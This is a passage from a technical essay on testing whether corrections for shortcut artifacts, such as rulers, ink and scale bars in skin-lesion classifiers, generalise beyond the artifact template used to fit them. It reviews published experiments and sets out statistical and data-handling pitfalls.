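Their counts for individual scenes support this for the CLIP-type models. Among those with over 90% accuracy on clean scenes, handwriting misled a model in about 359 scenes on average. The typed word also misled it in 341 of these (95%), and in another 154 scenes where the handwriting had no effect. A test with typed text therefore finds nearly all the failures that handwriting causes but overstates how common they are.

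The match was weaker for larger models that answer questions about a picture. On average, handwriting misled these models in about 325 scenes and typed text misled them in 297, but only 201 of the scenes where handwriting misled them, or 62%, were also ones where typed text did. Two artifact styles can therefore cause about the same loss of accuracy while causing errors on different images. Some of the disagreement could be chance variation in the models' answers.

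In these uncorrected models, typed and handwritten words often have similar effects, which is a reason to expect a correction for one to transfer somewhat to the other. The experiment can't show how far a correction would transfer, because it didn't test one. Similar effects don't guarantee transfer, since two rulers can raise the melanoma score equally and still shift the activations in different directions.

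### Six scale bars on the same moles

Text might be an unusually favourable case, because letters have to look similar whoever writes them. Rulers and scale bars don't have to, and a commercial skin-lesion classifier reacted very differently to different scale bars. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a network approved for sale and trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers, one at a time, to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas.

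Without a scale bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles. Four of the six bars lowered this to between 0% and 43.9%, and the other two caused no significant drop. With the worst bar, the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. None of the six significantly changed the share of melanomas detected, which was 87.0% without a bar.

Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUC, which was 0.953 without a bar. The lowest value was 0.520, little better than guessing. The other two bars that caused many false alarms had no significant effect on the AUC. They may have raised the scores of moles and melanomas by similar amounts, which would push many moles over the threshold without changing the order of the lesions much. With only 23 melanomas, the test could also have missed a moderate drop in AUC.

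An experimenter who pasted in one of the two bars without a significant effect would find little for a correction to fix. The effects of the six bars also vary much more than in the worked example of sampling styles, which assumed a standard deviation of 0.10 between styles. The false-alarm rate was 12% without a bar and between 56% and 100% with the four harmful ones, so the standard deviation among the six must be roughly 0.3. Even an average over eight styles would then have a standard error of about 0.11, compared with 0.04 in the earlier example. These figures describe the effects before correction, and the effects that remain afterward could be more alike.

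Winkler and colleagues' result shows that not every scale bar can stand in for the rest when measuring how much this network relies on them. They did not correct the network, so the result doesn't show whether a correction fitted on one bar would work on another. They recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for such networks unless something counteracts the bars' effect.

### Two kinds of noise

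The most extreme failure on an unseen style was with image noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. A network trained and tested on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, recognised the objects better than people did. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was about 6% accurate on uniform noise, no better than guessing.

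The two kinds of noise look much the same to people, and informal comparisons suggested that people cope with both about equally well. Both experiments used the same objects and basic network, and differed only in how well the test noise matched the training noise. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks beat people on the distortions used in training but generalised very poorly to others.

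*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduces ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten distortions including plasma noise, checkerboards and sparkles, and compares results on it with results on the earlier ImageNet-C. It also relates a network's error on each distortion to a measure of how far that distortion is from the changes made to the training images. A ruler test could use a similar scale, because a held-out ruler may differ from the fitted one in colour alone or in colour, width and markings.

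The size of the failure with noise is a poor guide to its size with rulers. Noise degrades the whole picture, including the object the network has to recognise, while a ruler usually leaves most of the lesion visible. Geirhos and colleagues also trained their networks to recognise objects despite noise, rather than removing a cue the networks had learned. The warning against judging similarity by eye still applies to rulers.

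### When the gender direction is gone but the bias remains

Researchers studying gender bias in word embeddings also used the same direction to correct the bias and to measure how well the correction worked. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, and words used in similar ways get similar vectors. One debiasing method finds a direction that represents gender and removes it from words that should be neutral, such as job titles.

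In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods. The bias fell substantially by the methods' own definition, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover it from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. They concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction, and the second is its value on another feature that tends to correlate with that position.

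| Word | Before | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.9, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.8, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |
| plumber | (0.9, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| mechanic | (0.8, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |

Every word now scores zero along the gender direction, so the measure shows no bias. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "plumber", and a program could sort the four words into their original groups using only the second number.

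Among the artifact corrections, the closest parallel to Gonen and Goldberg's result is RR-ClArC evaluated with a TCAV score along the same direction h that the correction uses. Their result concerns the direction, not the examples used to fit it, so fitting h on more styles of ruler might not solve the problem.

Information can also remain in word vectors without affecting a decision. Being able to recover gender from the vectors doesn't prove that a program using them will treat men and women differently. Similarly, a classifier could still detect a ruler from the activations of a corrected skin-lesion network even if the diagnosis no longer depends on the ruler. Detecting it would not, on its own, show that the correction had failed.

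## What do images that carry the artifact naturally show?

The natural subset of a skin-lesion test set consists of photographs taken with a ruler in the frame. In a large archive, these rulers probably come from more than one maker, so a correction that suppresses only the pasted template should do much worse on these photographs than on the biased test set.

Some photographs in a natural subset are more informative than others. When a ruler lies beside a melanoma, a network that treats rulers as a sign of melanoma gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The shortcut causes errors on harmless moles with rulers, so a test should compare the correction's gain on harmless moles with pasted rulers to its gain on those with real ones.

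The invented accuracies below show how three corrections might look:

| Test images | Before correction | Generalises | Suppresses only the template | Diagnoses melanoma less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles, pasted ruler | 50% | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Moles, real ruler | 55% | 80% | 57% | 81% |
| Melanomas, real ruler | 94% | 80% | 93% | 79% |
| Moles, no ruler | 86% | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| Melanomas, no ruler | 80% | 80% | 80% | 54% |

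The correction that suppresses only the template gains 33 points on pasted rulers and 2 on real ones. The last column describes a network that has become less likely to diagnose melanoma in general. On photographs with real rulers, it performs almost the same as the network whose correction generalises. The two differ clearly only on ruler-free photographs, where the network in the last column misses 46% of the melanomas.

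Overall accuracy on the natural subset would be misleading here. Suppose the subset contains 300 melanomas and 100 moles, because doctors in this archive mostly measured melanomas. The correction that generalises then lowers overall accuracy from 84% to 80%, since the network no longer uses the ruler to recognise melanomas. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, likewise expect a robust model to score worse than one that exploits the artifact when both are tested on images that follow the training correlation.

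### Real collars and brightened X-rays

Dreyer and colleagues ran both kinds of test, but on different artifacts. They used inserted brightness on hand X-rays and real collars in the hair-colour task. The table gives accuracies in percent. The networks in the "none" rows had the same ten rounds of fine-tuning as the others but no correction, so extra training alone can't explain the differences.

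| Network | Correction | X-rays, clean | X-rays, brightened | Faces, clean | Faces, real collars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | 78.8 | 49.8 | 93.7 | 82.8 |
| VGG-16 | P-ClArC | 78.9 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 60.8 |
| VGG-16 | RR-ClArC | 78.8 | 77.7 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 75.1 | 46.3 | 96.8 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 75.0 | 70.7 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-18 | RR-ClArC | 71.1 | 74.2 | 95.8 | 75.3 |
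| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 78.2 | 44.3 | 96.6 | 58.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 65.2 | 35.1 | 96.8 | 55.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RR-ClArC | 77.6 | 70.3 | 92.0 | 77.6 |

On VGG-16, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC were nearly tied on brightened X-rays, but on real collars P-ClArC fell to 60.8% and RR-ClArC rose to 92.6%. The projection step in P-ClArC damaged the whole hair-colour classifier. Its clean accuracy on faces fell from 93.7% to 56.6%, when guessing between the two answers would give 50%. P-ClArC's poor result on collars is therefore weak evidence that the brightness test had hidden a failure to cover enough kinds of collar. The share of relevance on the collar also fell, from 13.6% to 4.3%, which would have looked like a success if it had been the only measure.

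ResNet-18 is a better case because P-ClArC left its clean accuracy intact. The gap between clean and brightened X-rays shrank from 28.8 points to 4.3, while the gap between clean faces and faces with collars shrank only from 38.5 to 32.1. RR-ClArC more than closed the first gap and closed about half of the second. These results fit the idea that corrections work better on a drawn template than on natural artifacts, but they fit other explanations equally well. The brightness shift is the same in every X-ray, while collars vary and tend to appear with neckties, jackets and short hair. If the network also uses neckties to predict dark hair, removing its reliance on collars leaves that cue in place. The clean and collar photographs also show different people, whereas the brightened X-rays are copies of the clean ones.

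To isolate the effect of a shared template, an experimenter would have to fit the correction on one pasted collar, then test the same network on that collar and on real ones. Dreyer and colleagues did not make this comparison, since they fitted h on real collars and ran no test on pasted ones.

The natural test also changed the ranking of the methods. RRR had not helped VGG-16 on brightened X-rays, but it reached 91.2% on collars, 1.4 points behind RR-ClArC. The standard errors of those two results are 1.7 and 1.6 points, so the collar test doesn't show which of the two methods is better. ResNet-18's gain of 6.1 points from P-ClArC is also uncertain, with standard errors of about 3 points before and after the correction.

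The table gives one accuracy for all collar wearers, although the shortcut should cause errors mainly on blonde ones. The shortcut lowers ResNet-18's accuracy so much that blonde people probably count heavily in the score, either because the subset contains many of them or because the score averages the accuracies for the two hair colours. Separate figures for blonde and dark-haired collar wearers would show whether RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the first group while reducing it on the second.

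### Real ink on the same lesions

A clinic can produce the matching copies that natural subsets lack by photographing skin before and after adding the artifact. Winkler's group did this in an earlier study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), using harmless moles and a gentian violet surgical marker. A network approved for medical use in Europe correctly classified 84.1% of the 107 moles before marking and 45.8% afterwards, which means about 41 more false alarms. The study used only one kind of ink, but the ink was physically applied to the skin, so the markings had no cut edge and followed no drawing rule.

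The researchers also cropped the marked photographs by hand so that mainly the lesion remained. Accuracy on moles then rose to 97.2%, compared with 84.1% for the unmarked originals. Removing the ink can't explain the whole improvement, because the originals had no ink either. Cropping evidently changed something else that affected the network, perhaps the lesion's apparent size or the amount of surrounding skin. An experimenter who estimates the effect of artifacts by cropping them out of a natural subset would therefore overestimate it.

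In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) used this set of 130 lesions to test ways of removing a model's reliance on ink and rulers. For the ink test, they used the group's marked photographs. They couldn't obtain the group's ruler images, so for the ruler test they digitally pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs.

Their methods act during training and use no artifact direction. They add a second output, trained to detect the ink or ruler from the network's internal features, and train the earlier layers to make that detection fail. "Learning Not to Learn" (LNTL) reverses the second output's training signal when it reaches the earlier layers. "Turning a Blind Eye" (TABE) trains the features so that the second output does no better than an even guess. CLGR combines the two methods.

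To make the shortcut strong, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei removed photographs of harmless moles with ink from the training set and added many altered copies of photographs of melanomas with ink. They did the same for rulers. The table gives the AUC, averaged over six training runs. The two "plain" columns differ because the ink and ruler experiments used separately trained networks.

| Method | Plain | Real ink | Plain | Pasted ruler |
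|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

LNTL reduced the gap caused by ink by 61% and the gap caused by rulers by 27%, while TABE reduced the ink gap by 8% and the ruler gap by 68%. A method's result on a pasted ruler would therefore have been a poor guide to its result on real ink, though the artifacts differ in kind as well as in origin. The corrections learned from artifacts in photographs from the public ISIC archive. The test set's author confirmed that its lesions are not in that archive, so the patients are new, but surgeons may have used similar ink in both sets of images.

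AUC can also understate the harm, and may have done so for two of the scale bars. In the 2019 study, ink roughly halved the share of moles the network classified correctly, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922.

According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, Winkler and colleagues compared digital rulers with real ones on the skin and found no statistically significant difference in their effect. This supports pasting rulers into images to measure how much an uncorrected network relies on them. But the two kinds of ruler may still differ in their effect after a correction, as typed and handwritten words may.

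### Splits that reverse the correlation

Researchers can also build a demanding test from existing photographs by choosing which ones go into the training and test sets. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) describes such a split, called a trap set, for seven artifacts, including rulers, ink, hair and dark corners. It divides ISIC 2019 so that an artifact associated with melanoma in training tends to appear with harmless lesions in the test. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how likely each photograph is to be assigned this way rather than at random.

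With a random split, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.142 in the training set and 0.162 in the test set. At full strength, it was 0.352 in training and −0.335 in the test set. The correlation did not reverse for gel bubbles, where it was slightly positive in both sets, or for skin patches, where it was negative in both.

At full strength, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.58, hardly better than guessing. Bissoto and colleagues also trained with GroupDRO, which concentrates on whichever group of images the network handles worst. They formed a group for each combination of artifacts and diagnosis that occurred in the data, such as harmless lesions with a ruler and dark corners. GroupDRO raised the AUC to 0.68.

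They raised the score further, to 0.74, by altering the test photographs. Their "NoiseCrop" procedure replaces everything outside the lesion with random coloured pixels and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture. On these images, even the ordinarily trained network scored above 0.72. It had therefore learned useful features of lesions despite the strong shortcut, and the surroundings had been distorting its predictions. But only the increase from 0.58 to 0.68 comes from changing the network. The other results show how the networks perform when most of the artifacts are removed from the input.

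The 2023 paper by Bissoto and colleagues keeps the photographs intact and changes the features instead. A person marks points on each test image, half on the lesion and half on artifacts such as rulers and ink. For each channel c in the network's last feature layer, the method computes

S_c = α·P_c − (1 − α)·N_c

where P_c is the channel's total activation at the lesion points, N_c is its total at the artifact points and α sets their relative weight. It keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores and switches off the rest. With 40 points per image, this raised the AUC on the hardest trap test from 0.584 to 0.750.

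Bissoto and colleagues also tried placing the second half of the points anywhere in the background instead of on artifacts. With 40 points and α = 0.4, the AUC was 0.733 for both placements, so targeting the artifacts made no difference at that setting. The AUC of 0.750 came from placing points on artifacts with α = 0.2, which gives those points more weight.

This method is tested on the same ruler it takes information from. This is harmless here because a clinic would also mark the rulers in its own photographs. A correction fitted in advance has no access to the clinic's rulers, so a test that gives it that access doesn't match how the correction will be used.

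Trap sets have no paste marks and use thousands of photographs (6,182 in the 2022 test set). However, they can't isolate how much a network relies on rulers, because several correlations reverse at once. The training and test photographs also come from the same archive, so most ruler styles in the test probably occur in training too.

Bissoto and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2022 by testing on four sets of skin images from outside ISIC 2019, each with 200 to 872 images. Performance improved only on the sets whose artifacts resembled those in training. The researchers suggest that their networks had learned to ignore a known set of artifacts without learning to prefer medically meaningful features. Of the results on real photographs discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that a correction helps only with familiar artifacts. However, it concerns training methods and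 kinds of artifact, and the outside sets differ in more than their artifacts. *EPVT* (2023) proposes another training method for skin images and likewise uses six trap sets along with separate test sets whose artifacts or other attributes differ from those of the training images.

An earlier method by Bissoto and others reached an AUC of only 0.54 on a trap test. According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, that work used LNTL with seven detecting outputs, one per artifact, and concluded that the method wasn't ready for the task. But in their own tests against ink, LNTL was the best of their three methods, and they suggest that the seven outputs in the earlier work may have interfered with one another. The tests also differ, since a trap test reverses several correlations at once and the ink test adds a single artifact to each lesion.

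### When doctors decide where the rulers go

Doctors choose which moles to measure, and they may choose a mole because it is large, irregular or growing. Such a mole is harder to tell from a melanoma even without a ruler. In the invented example, the uncorrected network correctly classified 86% of the moles without rulers and 55% of those with real rulers, a gap of 31 percentage points. If a network that ignored rulers would classify only 75% of the second group correctly, then 11 of those points come from the moles themselves, and even a perfect correction would not remove them.

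Comparing the same photographs before and after correction avoids part of this problem, because the moles are equally difficult both times. But a gain of 20 points may still come from a general shift towards "harmless", as in the last column of the example, and a small gain may mean that the ruler caused few of the errors. Matching moles with and without rulers by size, body site and clinic makes it easier to judge whether the ruler caused few errors, but it accounts only for differences that someone recorded.

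### Missing and wrong labels

Researchers also have to identify which photographs contain a ruler. For ISIC 2019, Bissoto and colleagues used classifiers trained on artifact labels from the 2018 collection. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei labelled rulers by hand. For ink, they used a colour rule and checked its results by hand.

Wrong labels make the groups more alike. If a fraction a of the "ruler" moles have no ruler and a fraction b of the "no ruler" moles do have one, the measured difference between the groups is

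measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

provided the errors are unrelated to how the network responds. With a and b both at 20%, the 31-point difference in the example shrinks to about 19. A tester might then decide that the network hardly relied on rulers.

This condition often isn't met. A program that searches for rulers finds clear, typical ones more easily than faint or half-hidden ones. Searching along the artifact direction h also reintroduces template leakage, even though the artifacts are real, because the search tends to miss the same rulers that the correction misses.

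Images still need careful labelling even when the network's explanations are clustered. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender labelled their images once with known groups and once with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters these explanations. They report that the method worked poorly when features were complex or one group was very small.

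### Too few images that contradict the shortcut

A strong shortcut leaves few counterexamples. If 95% of the ruler photographs show melanomas, an archive with 800 of them has only 40 moles with rulers. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error with 40 images is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. A margin of 5 points would take some 320 moles. Even this counts only the variation between images, not between ruler styles.

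Comparing accuracy before and after correction can be more precise when both measurements use the same images instead of separate groups. Suppose accuracy on the 40 moles rises from 50% to 70%, with ten predictions changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The margin of error for the 20-point gain is about 16 points, compared with about 21 if the experimenter had tested two separate groups of 40. Reporting how many predictions changed in each direction lets readers calculate this margin.

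The shortage also affects the correction itself, because an experimenter has to choose the penalty strength and other settings on validation images, and the informative ones are again moles with rulers. If 100 of 1,000 validation photographs have rulers and 95 of those show melanomas, only five show moles with rulers, and each one changes the accuracy on this group by 20 percentage points. Suppose one penalty strength would be right on 60% of such moles in the long run and another on 80%. If their errors are independent, the worse one will score at least as well as the better one on five moles about 36% of the time. With 50 moles, this would happen about 2% of the time.

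Delzer and Bender designed their comparison of correction methods around this problem. They also kept the shortcut in the validation set, so that images contradicting it were very scarce. They conclude that this scarcity makes it unreliable to tune settings or choose between finished models. They argue that earlier evaluations often had plenty of such images, through manual selection or a very large dataset, and so overestimated how well the methods work in practice. The trap-set experiments by Bissoto and colleagues also support this. When they chose GroupDRO's settings with information from the test, they reached an AUC of 0.77, higher than their best result without it.

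Natural counterexamples are few, and any used for tuning can no longer provide a fair test. If researchers use the same 40 moles to set the penalty strength and measure the final accuracy, the measured accuracy will be too high, and the correction may be fitted to the rulers in those images. Tuning on 20 moles and testing on the other 20 avoids this, but widens the margin of error to 20 points.

### Reading pasted and natural results together

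Neither test is sufficient, and their results can combine in four ways. The natural column refers to images whose label contradicts the shortcut.

| Gain on pasted artifacts | Gain on natural artifacts | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | The correction works on the styles in the archive, or the network now favours the label that the shortcut opposes | Accuracy on artifact-free images of both classes |
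| large | small | The correction suppresses only the template, or the natural artifacts caused few errors | How the uncorrected network reacts when the natural artifact is covered |
| small | large | The paste mark or the covered area causes the remaining errors, or the network now favours one label | A plain pasted strip, and artifact-free images of both classes |
| small | small | The correction failed, or the network relied little on the artifact | Both gaps before correction |

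Template leakage would produce a large gain on pasted rulers and a small gain on real ones, but so could real rulers that cause few errors, so that explanation needs testing. Suppose the uncorrected network misclassifies about 45% of the moles with real rulers. The experimenter covers each ruler with matching skin and runs the same network again. If the error rate is still about 40%, the rulers account for about 5 points, and no correction could have gained much more than that. If the error rate drops to 20%, the rulers account for about 25 points, and a correction that gained only 2 has missed nearly all of the effect.

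Covering a ruler can change the output for reasons unrelated to the ruler, as cropping did in the ink study. Covering a strip of the same size in photographs without rulers estimates that effect. If the strip changes few predictions, most of the 25 points are due to the rulers, and the correction's large gain on pasted rulers does not carry over to the rulers in the archive.

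## How independent must test artifacts be, and how should they be collected?

How much the test rulers must differ from the rulers used to build the correction depends on the claim. Suppose a hospital's only scanner prints the same stamp in the same corner of every image. An experimenter can test whether this stamp still affects the diagnosis by using the same stamp on images of new patients, because every future image from the scanner will carry it too. But testing with one ruler isn't enough to support a claim about rulers in general.

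The rule behind this comes from a survey of errors in 17 scientific fields by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They describe eight types of data leakage, including dependence between training and test samples. Such dependence counts as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. They mention a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on other observations of patients it had trained on. That test would have been fine for a claim about patients already in the data.

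Applied to artifacts, the rule gives a different test for each claim:

| Claim | Artifacts in the test | Images in the test |
|---|---|---|
| "This scanner's stamp no longer matters" | The same stamp | New patients, same scanner |
| "Rulers of the kinds in this archive no longer matter" | New exemplars of the known styles | New patients from the archive |
| "Rulers no longer matter" | Several styles that played no part in the correction | Clean images with pasted rulers, and real ruler photographs from other hospitals |

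Kapoor and Narayanan also count a skewed choice of test cases as leakage. One of their examples is research on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A test meant to cover all the rulers in an archive has the same weakness if the tester pastes in only sharp, fully visible ones. It should also include the archive's blurred and half-hidden rulers.

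### What the same template can settle

When researchers draw an artifact themselves, they have a known answer to check against, sometimes even for how much a network relies on the artifact. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) compared ways of measuring which concepts a network relies on. They trained ten VGG-16 networks on versions of ISIC 2019 in which between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images carried a drawn microscope circle. The network trained at 0% had never seen the circle, so any reliance on it that a method reported was an error. A linear probe, which tries to detect the circle from the activations, attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. The researchers' own method stayed below 1% in the last two layers. This comparison would not have worked with real rulers, because nobody knows how much a network trained on real photographs relies on them.

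A drawn artifact also isolates one cause, which is hard to do with natural features. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) wanted control classifiers that had each learned one known feature of skin lesions. For the "blue-whitish veil", they grouped real images by how strongly another network detected the veil. The groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. Their method for identifying what a classifier uses failed when tested on this control, and they traced the failure to the control itself. If an experimenter instead stamps a random half of the images, the two halves differ systematically only in the stamp.

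If a correction can't remove the effect of the artifact template it was built on, and the remaining gap doesn't come from covered skin, the failure is conclusive and there is no point in collecting other rulers. A partial failure is just as easy to interpret. *S²COPE* (2026) deals with coloured patches that appear beside harmless lesions in the ISIC archive. When the researchers inserted a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that their classifier had recognised, the classifier misclassified 74.9% of them. Retraining on filtered data lowered this to 59.9%, so most of the shortcut remained, however similar the inserted patches were to those in the training data.

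Passing the same-template test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose 95% of the corrections that work on every ruler would pass, and so would 95% of those that suppress only the template. A pass then leaves the odds between the two unchanged, and supports only the claim that the correction suppresses the template. The test is still worth running first, because it takes little effort and can save weeks of collecting.

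### Recording where each ruler came from

For the wider claims, the experimenter has to record each exemplar's source image, lesion, patient, hospital, camera and ruler style to know which exemplars belong together.

Public archives supply only part of this. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ISIC 2019 training images come with the patient's approximate age and sex, the body site and a lesion number. The lesion number is missing for 2,084 of the 25,331 images. The others show 11,848 lesions, so each of these lesions appears about twice on average. The metadata have no field for the camera or the maker of a ruler. But the ISIC releases from 2016 to 2020 draw on 18 smaller collections, and the collection's name can serve as a rough substitute for the hospital.

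Labels for the artifacts themselves have improved. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) provides masks for ISIC 2019 images, covering 3,445 with rulers, 621 with ink and 9,187 with dark corners or frames. ChimeraNet, a network built for this purpose, produced the ruler masks, which were corrected by hand where needed. The masks put rulers and hair in the same file, so the two must be separated before a ruler can be cut out, and they don't record styles. A collection of tissue images described in *HistoART* (2025) comes closer to supporting a split by style. It has pixel-level labels for six kinds of artifact, including air bubbles and tissue folds, and lists its images by scanner and staining protocol.

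In *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) urges researchers to add artifact labels themselves. As an example of what these labels can reveal, he reports that average recall in the 2019 ISIC challenge was 0.70 for all melanomas but 0.53 for those with pen marks. In the training data, pen marks were more common in images of two other skin conditions.

Experimenters will mostly sort rulers into styles by eye, using tick spacing, colour, numerals and any printed logo. When two rulers might be the same model, it is safer to treat them as one style, because splitting a single style by mistake can put the same ruler into both the correction and the test. Merging two different styles by mistake only reduces the number of styles by one.

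### Copies under other names

The same photograph can appear several times in an archive. Cassidy and colleagues removed 14,310 duplicates from the ISIC training sets of 2016 to 2020, some of which also had copies in the test sets. Of 35 well-cited papers that used ISIC images, only five mentioned removing duplicates.

Comparing files misses some copies, because some of the duplicates had different names and others had been resized, so their data no longer matched. Cassidy and colleagues ran four image-similarity measures for 72 hours each and found only false matches. *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset* had more success with a combination of methods. Matching ISIC numbers identified 146 images that the new collection shared with ISIC challenge data. A program then compared image hashes (short codes that are similar for similar pictures), and people checked its suggestions by hand, which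 identified 33 more shared images under different numbers. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* provides file lists for six skin-image test sets, with dermatologist-confirmed near-duplicates removed.

Copies can also be flipped or rotated. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a dental benchmark, found that 259 of 1,500 test images had near-duplicates in the training set, and 135 of these matched only after a reflection or a half turn. Removing all 259 only changed the detector's score from 0.7709 to 0.7719. So duplicates don't always inflate a result, but the experimenter can't know whether they did before removing them.

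For a ruler test, the search should also run on the cut-out rulers. Whole photographs match mostly on skin, so comparing them will miss the same ruler beside two different moles.

Removing duplicates doesn't make the remaining images independent. Cassidy and colleagues deliberately kept photographs of the same lesion at different magnifications, and a ruler that appears in one of these photographs probably appears in the next. ISIC Archive's *ISIC Balanced* page lists their cleaned and balanced set as 9,810 images with 6,558 specified lesions and 1,513 specified patients.

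### Searching with the fitted direction

Looking through 25,000 photographs for rulers is slow. The iterative search that Pahde and colleagues describe in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* saves a lot of work by limiting inspection to the images that score highest along the artifact direction h, but it favours rulers like the ones the experimenter already has.

The linear model from earlier shows how strong this preference can be. If h is fitted on one ruler style and clean photographs score zero on average, photographs with that style average 1.0 and those with a new style average 0.3. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the archive holds 10,000 unlabelled photographs, of which 100 have the fitted style, 100 have a new style and 9,800 are clean. About 100 photographs then score above 0.75. Roughly 84 of them have the fitted style, 13 are clean and 4 have the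 new style.

Fitting h again barely helps. If the first direction came from 20 photographs, the new one comes from 104 of the old style and 4 of the new, and the new style's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.33. Finding half of the new rulers by going further down the first direction's list would mean inspecting nearly 1,300 photographs.

If the experimenter then splits the photographs from the first search into a fitting set and a test set, about 95% of the rulers in both sets will have the same style, even if the split is by patient.

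Existing labels can't show that a search missed an artifact if the labellers missed it too. Pahde and colleagues used labels from Anders and colleagues to measure how well their search ranks real rulers. In such a measurement, a photograph with an unlabelled ruler counts as clean, so a search that overlooks the ruler is scored as correct. What a search finds also depends on the method. When Pahde and colleagues clustered a network's explanations by pixel, the ruler photographs were scattered among the others, but they formed a group when the explanations came from an inner layer.

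Searching along h is acceptable for collecting exemplars to fit the correction. A narrow set of exemplars makes the correction narrower, but it doesn't make the result look better than it is. The test exemplars should come from a person's search through randomly chosen photographs, or from a detector unrelated to the corrected network. A random sample also shows which artifacts the search along h missed. If 2% of the archive's photographs contain rulers, a sample of 500 should contain about ten, and the experimenter can count how many of those the search had found.

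### Splitting, cutting and pasting

The experimenter has to split the photographs before fitting a direction, drawing a mask or training a program to locate rulers. All photographs of one ruler style go into the same part, which is used for fitting, for tuning the penalty strength or for testing. If a patient has photographs with two different rulers, splitting by style can put that patient into two parts, and the simplest solution is to drop the patient's test photographs.

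The corrected network should not be used to cut out the test patches. *CAMEO* (2026) shows how an error in a mask can spread. Many photographs in HAM10000, which makes up a large part of ISIC 2019, have a bright ruler in the upper right corner. The researchers made masks from a map of the regions that influenced their network, and the map consistently highlighted this ruler. Unless they suppressed it, the ruler ended up in the mask and in every new training image they built with that mask. In a ruler test, the opposite error is more worrying, because any part of the ruler missing from the mask, like the white plastic body in the earlier example, would never reach the test.

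Cutting artifacts out by hand avoids this. A separate tool such as ChimeraNet is faster but needs checking. On HAM10000 it classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but this overstates how well it finds artifacts, because most pixels show neither hair nor a ruler. Its masks overlapped the true ones by only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChimeraNet also builds on a pre-trained EfficientNet, so if the corrected network is also an EfficientNet, the two may miss the same details.

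When pasting in a ruler, the experimenter should vary its position, size and colour over the ranges found in real photographs. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a much narrower range. The researchers imitated a dermatologist's marks by adding four dots to each synthetic skin image at random positions, but every dot had a radius of 30 pixels and was the same purple. That is enough to show that a model reacts to such dots, but a correction tested only on them might still fail on a thin blue line.

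The cut edge needs variation too. A common way to soften it is to mix the ruler r with the skin x at each pixel,

new pixel = α·r + (1 − α)·x

where α is 1 inside the ruler and falls to 0 over a few pixels at its edge. If the paired gap is clearly larger with a hard edge than with a soft one, the network is reacting partly to the cut. None of this variation creates a new style, however. A thousand recoloured and resized copies of one ruler still have the same numerals and the same pattern of ticks.

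The natural subset must exclude every photograph that supplied a patch for fitting, tuning or testing, and it should also exclude other photographs of the same lesion. The sources of the test patches must be left out because, if the same rulers appear in both the pasted test and the natural one, agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence.

The experimenter should freeze the test set before comparing any corrections. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop a ruler as "unrealistic" after seeing the preferred method fail on it. Rahman and colleagues wrote each decision rule into the code before the run that tested it. For one rule, they also printed a SHA-256 fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the file, before computing the labels for that test. Their original audit failed by its own rule, and they reported the failure. For a ruler test, one fingerprint can cover the list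 of photographs, the pasted images and the rule for choosing the best correction.

### Twelve styles of ruler

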